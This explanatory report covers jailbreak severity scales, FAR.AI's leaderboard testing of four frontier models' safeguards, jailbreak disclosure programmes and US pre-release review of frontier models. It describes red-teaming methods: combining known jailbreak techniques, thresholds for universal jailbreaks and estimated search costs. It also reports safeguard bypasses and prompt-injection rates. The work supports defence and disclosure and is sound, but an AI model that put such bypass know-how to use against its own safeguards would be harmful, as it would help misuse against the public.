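The Forum's floor would matter if the jailbreak did an expert's work on a single flaw, needed many attempts by a skilled user, and was known only to a trusted researcher. Its CJS total would be 4 out of 16, and the rater would have to use discretion to raise the level, whereas the floor would raise a low rating automatically.

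The Forum's arrangement is the better of the two because it reflects that a point of capability gain may matter more than a point on another component. But it also gives more weight to the score people are most likely to dispute, as they did over the Amazon finding. A developer that scored such a finding 1 instead of 2 could lower both the ceiling and the severity.

Kumari writes that capability gain covers any "new or restricted capability" the jailbreak unlocks. It is also unclear whether "restricted" includes anything the model's own safeguards block. If it does, a jailbreak could score above zero even when a free scanner does the same job, while CJS would rate it CJS-0. The Amazon finding might therefore be informational under CJS but higher on the other scale. The Forum could settle this in its next version by specifying which tools the rater must compare the jailbreak with.

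Like CJS, the framework rates the jailbreak technique. Kumari reports that Microsoft would instead judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data.

### Does the framework replace CJS?

The Forum issued the framework in its own name. The framework probably grew out of the CJS work, since Anthropic and the three cloud companies that worked on CJS are all Forum members, and the two schemes use almost the same four measures. The Forum also has other members, so its framework has broader backing than a scale published by one developer.

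The Forum's framework hasn't formally replaced CJS. In late November, Anthropic still called CJS an early draft on its page about the scale, which didn't mention the Forum's framework. For now a developer could use either, so a report that rates a jailbreak "high" needs to specify the scale.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

To check a developer's rating, an outsider would need the jailbreak, the four scores, and the list of other tools the developer compared it with. Developers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 left out the scores too.

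Outsiders can still attack the models directly. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, did this in June and July 2026 through the developers' APIs, as a customer would. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) compares the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

The researchers used an AI model to help write 360 harmful requests, which they call attacker goals. The requests covered cyberattacks and four kinds of weapons: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive. Half asked for specific technical information that has little legitimate use, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

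FAR.AI then built 1,500 attacks by combining known jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and used the full set only for those that did well. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one area.

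| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

More than three quarters of the expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. For cyberattacks alone, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of that model would cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI's cost estimates assume that the attacker already has its software, so they are useful for comparing how hard the models are to break, not as black-market prices.

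Newer models weren't always harder to jailbreak. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

### How much the test proves

FAR.AI tested the four models under nearly identical conditions, but it tested Gemini two weeks before the others and first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting can't explain why those two did better.

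The evidence that Grok and Gemini had weak safeguards is strong. Software classified each attack as a success or a failure, and FAR.AI checked its results against human judgements of 600 responses. The software wrongly counted a failed attack as a success in 2.3 per cent of cases, but it missed 23.6 per cent of real successes. The counts of successful attacks on the two models are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

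The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less conclusive. If the software missed successes at that rate on every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to be recorded as working on 75 per cent. The errors were probably uneven, because FAR.AI recorded universal jailbreaks in biology even though the software missed a third of the successes there. Still, some jailbreaks just above the threshold could have gone uncounted.

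Random search can also miss attacks that work. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share of all possible attacks that would work is probably below about 0.3 per cent. But FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a share just under 0.3 per cent could still mean about 300,000 working combinations.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), claims that the two stronger models "did not fail once". The test supports a narrower claim, because an attack that worked on half the requests in an area wouldn't have counted as universal, though it could still be very useful to a criminal.

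Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they say can be especially effective against the best-defended models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. So a determined attacker may succeed against a model that FAR.AI couldn't break.

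FAR.AI isn't completely independent of the companies it ranks. It tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, whose model was one of the two that withstood its attacks. The detailed account of its methods helps outsiders judge the work, though FAR.AI kept some of its attacks private.

### What the Minimal Standard adds

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. The standard requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a listed set of jailbreaks. Known or easily discovered versions of those jailbreaks must not reliably produce usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several of them already use.

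The standard measures how well a model resists many attacks, while CJS and the Forum's framework measure how serious one successful attack is. A severity rating doesn't show how many similar jailbreaks exist. If one model has a single jailbreak rated high and another has 400, a list of each model's worst rating would make them look equally safe, but a criminal would find the second much easier to use.

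The standard doesn't measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, so an old, weak model could fail even if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. A very capable model could meet the standard and still have one secret jailbreak that deserves a critical rating. A customer comparing models would therefore want to know both whether each model meets the standard and how its jailbreaks are rated.

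FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. It would work best for ruling models out, because FAR.AI says that a model that fails has weaknesses competing developers know how to prevent, but that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. FAR.AI wrote both the standard and the test, so a government that adopted the standard would need other testers to be able to repeat the results.

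Gray Swan, the safety company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, launched another public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December (Gray Swan, 2026). It has 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chip maker Nvidia. Gray Swan funds the public tests itself, keeps control of the findings and lets others reuse the results.

The partnership doesn't seem to have protected Nvidia from a bad result. One of its open-weight models was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. It was compromised 94.3 per cent of the time, iAfrica reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weak models in FAR.AI's test. But the two results are for different models and kinds of attack, so they don't show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found.

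### The dispute over reporting channels

Researchers who find a jailbreak often have no good way to tell the developer. Barton-Cooper, of the research non-profit MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argued in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme.

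Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into a company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which bars them from publishing their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. The company grades each finding by criteria the researcher can't see.

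A good argument for some secrecy is that criminals could immediately use a working jailbreak if a researcher published it before the developer could block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the NDAs have no time limit and don't clearly allow a researcher to warn other developers. If a jailbreak worked on three companies' models, the first company to receive the report might fix its own model while the other two remained exposed.

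Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the June shutdown, has much better terms. Anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between its two programmes to outside pressure after the shutdown. That is plausible, although it is also harder to limit the harm from published instructions for a biological weapon than from a published software flaw, which the software's maker can fix.

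Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing problems such as jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried two of Google's tools. One lets the user mark an answer as unsafe, but gives no acknowledgement and no space to explain the jailbreak. The other is a form for legal complaints that doesn't guarantee any action. Google's argument doesn't explain why a researcher can't send it the details of a jailbreak, even if a lasting fix takes a long time.

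Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from inviting jailbreak reports. A record that a company knew about a dangerous jailbreak could help victims prove negligence, and a critical rating would make that record more damaging. Developers therefore have a legal as well as a commercial reason to rate their own jailbreaks leniently.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. For cyber jailbreaks, the Forum's framework partly meets the first request. An appeal would do more to make the ratings credible, because the expert could see the confidential jailbreak and check the capability-gain score.

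In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer and agree a date for publication. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers at six US universities released in July 2026, already sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, but developers can choose whether to respond. Gleave's organisation is paid to test models and might gain work from such a system. Even so, a clearinghouse would let researchers get a grade from someone other than the company whose model they broke, which most current programmes don't offer.

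## How does the US government review frontier models before release?

The US government reviews frontier models before release through two voluntary schemes. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, evaluates models under agreements with individual developers. Under a newer scheme, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models deserve special treatment. Officials have revealed little about the results of the first scheme and have refused to publish the rules of the second.

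### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Neither announcement included Amazon.

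The new agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before its public release and again afterwards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A second evaluation is useful because a developer may change a model's safeguards after the first. CAISI examines risks including cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian press report. OpenAI confirmed that it had given the government GPT-5.5 to test before its public release.

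Officials did not name the models CAISI had evaluated or say what they had changed in the older agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether any evaluation led a developer to delay a model or strengthen its safeguards.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. The June order then put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the scheme that followed. It doesn't mention CAISI, and the three agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent body. In the week that Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported a directive curbing CAISI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still examined Fable 5's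 old and new safeguards that month, before the export controls ended.

### Which models the June order covers

In late May, the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical version of the order after inviting AI executives to the event, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer could share it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The White House also added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

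Under the White House order, agencies set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through their classified cyber tests. The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before deciding whether a model has reached that threshold.

The order contains no figure for a model's size, cost or computing power. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* suggests that this could be a departure from the compute thresholds the government used before. The AI diffusion rule had such a threshold, so a developer could work out whether the rule applied by counting its own training operations. Under the June order, the developer has to ask the government. A clear advantage of testing ability directly is that a model with strong hacking skills can't escape review merely because it was cheap to train.

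The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking, it would fall outside the definition, although CAISI could still test it under its agreements.

### Thirty days before what?

The order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who would receive it early.

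The order allows the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. Press reports often describe the access as starting 30 days before public release instead. If a company plans to give a covered model to 50 banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have access from 30 January, two months before the public launch. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before the public does.

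The order doesn't set a pass mark either. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't specify what they or the developers should do if a test reveals a serious problem. A developer could fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead.

Early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under a separate part of the order, the Homeland Security Department must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government would help choose any participating developer's partners.

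### The clearinghouse

If several companies use powerful models to scan the same software, its maintainers could receive many reports of the same flaw, delaying fixes for more urgent ones. The order therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators within 30 days. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

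The administration launched the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued the government, describes it as voluntary and not backed by a new statute. Its members' obligations aren't public. GOLD EAGLE deals with software flaws, so it doesn't grade models or decide when a developer can release them.

### The promise not to require a licence

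The order's promise not to create a mandatory licence or permit applies only to the section that sets up the framework. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control law, so the requirement didn't contradict the text of the order.

The order also gives companies no legal rights against the government. If officials kept a developer's model for 40 days or rejected a proposed partner without explanation, for example, the developer couldn't sue on the basis of the order alone. It would need to rely on another law or on its agreement with the government.

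### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. The administration wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Based on the order, the framework should cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and the protection of developers' intellectual property while the government has access to their models.

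Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework. But neither they nor Meta had seen the details of the finished version before officials briefed the industry on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. People familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way.

Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended the briefing, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Google among the companies with access to the framework's details. Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later in August to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s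 AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

Semafor reported that people familiar with the framework told Politico its reviews would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) describes the framework as covering models whose developers don't release their code. If both accounts are right, the reviews leave out Chinese models and many open-weight ones. That would be a serious gap, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

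### The attempt to get the framework released

Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records. It sued four agencies on 1 September, asking for a quick decision because new models were already going through review. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) also points out that Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said GOLD EAGLE needed.

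The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index the government supplied.

| Records | Dates | What the index describes |
|---|---|---|
| One, of seven pages | 31 July 2026 | The framework itself |
| One, of seven pages | 24 May 2026 | A draft executive order, with discussion of the government's legal authority |
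| 28, totalling 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | Emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI laboratories which partners could have early access to a covered model |

The government claimed that releasing the records could gravely damage national security. It also cited protections for confidential business information, shared cybersecurity information, legal advice and internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed for its 6 November report.

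The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication in August, a White House official replied that being "unclassified" didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" something to everyone, which suggests that at least part of the framework was unclassified. In October, however, the government withheld every page, partly under FOIA's first exemption, which protects properly classified information. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the administration may have classified the document later.

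### Should the rules be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. If the NSA published its hacking exercises, developers could train models on the answers, and foreign governments might learn which weaknesses the agency knows about. A Semafor column argues that early access could give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

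There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the names of trusted partners secret. The government says it drew the list from developers' confidential customer lists. A foreign intelligence service could use the list to choose which companies to hack for access to an unreleased model.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for the review procedure. An attacker would gain little from knowing how a developer applies for review, how long each stage lasts, or whether a company can challenge the NSA's decision, but a developer needs this information to plan a release. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups accepted that some parts of the framework might need to stay secret but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The government maintains that it can't separate out any part of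 the seven pages for release, which is hard to believe when the order already lists the subjects those pages should cover.

The Semafor column offers a different defence, that the government has little to hide because the science of AI safety is still immature and nobody can certify a model as safe. This is a fair warning against expecting too much from the review. But if the framework has little in it, Congress has reason to read it before deciding whether to write stronger rules, which is why the coalition wanted lawmakers to have full access.

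Without the rules, outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats companies alike. If it designates one developer's model as covered but not a rival's equally capable one, the first developer may have to wait a month before it can serve its early partners, and neither the developer nor the public may be able to tell whether test results or politics explained the difference. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish them "baffling". Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, worried that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

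The secrecy may also give the largest companies an unfair advantage. A laboratory that has read the framework can schedule time for review and prepare the paperwork, while a start-up whose next model might be covered has to approach the government without knowing what it is agreeing to. Stan (2026) raises this concern in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Semafor found that people in the industry feared companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for review, which could make the scheme less effective.

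Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Critics sometimes overstate how complete this exclusion was. Some smaller companies attended on 4 August, as did Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models. Officials also discussed open-source models that day, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If the framework exempts open-weight models, their developers may have missed little, but those who weren't invited can't confirm that.

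Allied governments have the same problem. Axios could not establish whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners. A British bank that relies on American models cannot know whether it will get a new one when its American competitors do.

### What happened to later releases?

According to Protect Democracy's FOIA request, OpenAI agreed through informal negotiation, without a public order, to limit the distribution of its forthcoming models. Forlini reports that officials then worked closely with the company before its next major release, GPT-5.6, became generally available on 9 July. The earliest withheld email about trusted partners dates from 25 June, two weeks before the launch.

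This evidence suggests that OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public while officials decided who could have it first. It doesn't show how long the delay lasted or what the tests found. Some of the June records may also concern Mythos 5. The single Commerce Department letter could be the 26 June letter that partly restored access to that model.

| Model | Known government involvement before release |
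|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI supplied it for national-security testing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government reportedly helped to test Fable 5, then restricted both models after release |
| GPT-5.6 | Officials worked closely with OpenAI before the launch on 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google gave the government access, as it announced on 21 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not established: the withheld emails continue past its release but don't publicly identify a model |
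| Gemini 4 | Not established |

Astra should have been an obvious candidate for the framework, because OpenAI graded it Critical for cyber and it was the company's first major release after the framework was finished. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so a full 30-day review before release would have had to begin by 4 August, the day of the industry briefing and three days before OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical grade. The government may have started that early, or completed a shorter review, since 30 days is only the maximum. It may also have tested Astra under its older agreement with OpenAI.

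A company may also delay a release without the government asking it to. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety standards. A public record of when each review began and ended would help distinguish delays the government asked for from those a company chose.

The new arrangements have most clearly affected early customers. From 25 June to 17 September, the government sent developers 28 messages identifying partners cleared to receive a covered model before release, so it began clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. Protect Democracy claims that the executive branch is now choosing which products companies can release and which customers can use them. The messages support the claim about customers, at least for early access, but they don't show officials refusing to let a company release a model.

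### How voluntary is the scheme?

The scheme is voluntary in law, because the order doesn't require companies to submit models or penalize them for refusing. But Mondaq's law firm commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

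The White House was influencing who got powerful models before Trump signed the order. In spring 2026, it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend the Claude Mythos preview to another 70 organisations, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and its other users.

The export controls of 12 June showed every developer that, in a dispute with the government, officials could force a model off the market within hours, under a law unrelated to the voluntary framework. The controls weren't a punishment for refusing to join the framework, which didn't exist yet. The digital-rights group EFF called it haphazard to restrict Anthropic's models this way while similar models faced only voluntary review.

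Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, goes further, calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime". That isn't yet established, because a licensing authority can refuse permission and there is no public evidence that officials have refused to let a company release a model under the framework. The best test would be whether a developer could decline review and release a highly capable model without facing retaliation. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened because the government won't identify the participants.

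Companies have some protection in the courts. Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* reports that, in the separate dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company by calling it a supply-chain risk. A developer punished for refusing review might bring a similar case, although this ruling concerned retaliation for speech. The dispute had also begun in February, and a company whose main product was off the market might not be able to wait that long for a judgment. It therefore has good reason to cooperate even if it expects to win.

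### The White House accord and outside audits

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised independent external audits as well as internal controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The June order has no such outside check. Auditing the companies could show, for example, that one company's system for detecting misuse had stopped working, but it wouldn't show whether the NSA had set a sensible threshold or chosen trusted partners fairly.

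Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the accord itself sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks them. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's new AI task force, said on 17 October that the government had to turn them into action, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force is considering mandatory incident reports and has until about 1 February 2027 to make recommendations. Its reported charter also raises the possibility of a legal duty to tell the government about attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Anthropic voluntarily promised to do this in June, and a legal duty could extend the practice to other developers.

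## How much say do Amazon, Microsoft and Google have in the standards?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are connected with both schemes for rating jailbreaks, but the published drafts don't show which parts came from them. None of the three is known to have a veto over another developer's rating. Much of their influence comes from their market position. All three sell Anthropic's models, have invested or promised to invest in the company, and develop models that compete with Claude.

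### Overlapping roles

Suppose a researcher at Google finds a serious bypass of Claude's safeguards. Google Cloud sells Claude, so it would lose revenue if Anthropic had to withdraw the model, and Google's shares in Anthropic might lose value. But some customers would probably switch to Gemini, Google's own model. Google would also have helped draft the scale Anthropic uses to rate the bypass. An outsider who learned whether Google had reported the bypass still couldn't tell which of these interests had mattered most.

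By July 2026, Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and could add another $20 billion, according to Jacobs. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, with no voting rights or board seat. In April 2026 it committed another $10 billion, and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion in November 2025, but its main stake is in OpenAI, where it held about 27 per cent after the company's restructuring in October 2025. Amazon also agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions. Later funding rounds will have changed the percentages, and promised money doesn't yet give a company a stake.

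| Role | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of Claude models | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud |
| Investor in Anthropic | $13 billion invested, up to $20 billion more possible (July 2026) | Up to $5 billion promised (November 2025) | About 14 per cent (early 2025), then up to $40 billion promised (April 2026) |
| Investor in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion promised (February 2026) | About 27 per cent (October 2025) | No announced stake |
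| Developer of competing models | Nova | MAI | Gemini |
| Tester of Fable 5's safeguards | Its researchers found the June bypass | Not named as a finder | Not named as a finder |
| Member of the Frontier Model Forum | Since May 2024 | Founder | Founder |
| Part in the standards authority planned in September 2026 | Not named as a founder | Not named as a founder | Founder |

### What they have contributed to the ratings

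On 30 June, Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in drafting a common framework and invited other model providers to join. Its announcement included the four criteria that became the axes of the CJS scale, which it called "our current proposal". In the text of the fuller draft, published in July, Anthropic said it had been working on the framework with its Glasswing partners but named none of the three. It said it was building the framework on its own experience of preventing misuse, "assisted by feedback from our industry partners and the government".

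This wording suggests that Anthropic wrote the draft and the partners commented on it. The text lists no authors from the three companies, credits none of them with an axis or a rule, and directs comments to an Anthropic address. The companies may have had more influence in private, but the text doesn't show whether Microsoft, for example, asked for or opposed the rule that a capability gain of zero ends the scoring.

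The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework is no easier to attribute. As Ferreira reported, the proposal came from the Forum, whose members include Anthropic and all three companies. It gives capability gain more weight than the CJS draft does, so someone in the Forum presumably wanted to change Anthropic's weighting. Nobody has said publicly whether that was one of the cloud providers.

Microsoft has expressed the most distinct view. Kumari reported that it would judge an incident by its consequences instead of rating the technique. The difference may arise because a developer sees the prompt that got past its classifier, while a cloud provider is more likely to see what happened afterwards in the customer's account. The disagreement also shows that Forum members aren't committed to everything the Forum publishes.

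Amazon's best-documented contribution is the finding that made a rating scale seem urgent. Anthropic says Amazon then helped review the report and the evidence, which is the kind of assessment the scale is meant to standardise.

Google's role in drafting the standards is the least visible of the three. It had joined an effort to grade jailbreak reports, but in August 2026 its own programme for reporting security flaws still excluded jailbreaks.

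The three companies can also affect ratings by releasing models, because the CJS baseline depends on which tools are available. A stronger version of Gemini could lower the rating of a jailbreak of Fable 5, and so could a strong open-weight model that Amazon or Microsoft offered to every customer of its platform. The companies would not need a vote in any standards group to do this, and they might not intend it.

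### Inside the Frontier Model Forum

According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google and Microsoft are founding members and Amazon joined on 20 May 2024. To be admitted, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025). The second option seems to let a cloud provider qualify by distributing models at scale, even if its own models aren't among the best.

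The annual report also names each member's representative. Amazon's is a director at AWS, its cloud business. Google's is the head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind, its AI lab, and Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer. Amazon may therefore bring a distributor's concerns to the Forum and Google a developer's, but job titles are weak evidence of what people argue in meetings. Most of the representatives work on policy or governance, so other people probably do the technical work on a rating scale.

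Five of the six members, all except Meta, are linked by investment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested or promised to invest in Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft have done the same with OpenAI. Agreement among the six is still useful evidence that a standard is sound, because they compete hard for customers, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among six unconnected companies would be.

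The Forum, whose members include Amazon and Anthropic, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published an update in February 2026 on how members were sharing threats and vulnerabilities. It therefore had an arrangement for passing on such findings well before Fable 5 was released. It isn't clear whether the two companies used it in June, or whether it could have worked fast enough for a model already on sale.

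### Amazon as investor, seller and tester

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the withdrawal of a model. Amazon was also selling that model and had invested billions in the company that made it. Jacobs points out this dual role.

The episode can be seen as a success for outside testing because Amazon had something to lose by raising the problem. Bedrock customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and a long ban would have reduced the value of Amazon's investment. A company that thought only of those interests would have kept quiet, or raised the problem privately and hoped for a quick fix. Amazon also had a good security reason to look for bypasses, because its cloud hosts many organisations' systems that attackers might target with Fable 5. Within two days, its researchers found a technique that the testers hired before launch had missed. Anthropic disputed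 how much the finding mattered but still trained a classifier to block the technique.

Amazon arguably has a conflict of interest even if everyone there acted in good faith. It develops its own models and had promised OpenAI more money than it had invested in Anthropic, so it could gain as well as lose from Fable 5's absence. It didn't publish its report, so outsiders had to rely on descriptions from Anthropic, officials and the few experts who had read it. Amazon is also helping to write the scale for grading future such reports, including its own reports on other companies' models and other people's reports on Amazon's.

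Amazon's chief executive warned senior officials about Fable 5, and the government restricted the model the next day. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker first and allow time for a repair. A university group with Amazon's finding would have struggled to get a meeting with officials that week. Other companies were also in touch with officials, and by one account the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. Still, the episode suggests that a large cloud provider's access to government gave it more influence over Fable 5's release than any published standard did.

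The first interpretation better explains Amazon's decision to report. Amazon accepted a definite downside, and the published accounts contain no evidence that it hoped to win customers for its own models. But Amazon was not an independent tester, because it had stakes on both sides and kept its report confidential, so others could not check its work.

The June case also tells us only about a flaw that Amazon chose to report. The same financial interests that make this report credible would give Amazon a reason to stay silent about another flaw, particularly now that it has seen how severely the government may react. Google and Microsoft have the same incentive. If cloud providers are to test the models they sell, the tests they run and the bypasses they find would need to be published, so that somebody could notice if the reports stopped.

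### The planned standards authority

Google may soon have more say in the standards than Amazon or Microsoft. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on an industry standards body. Stan writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight. They are modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

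The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look better than it is. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A body founded by three AI companies would have neither mandatory membership nor government supervision unless Congress required them.

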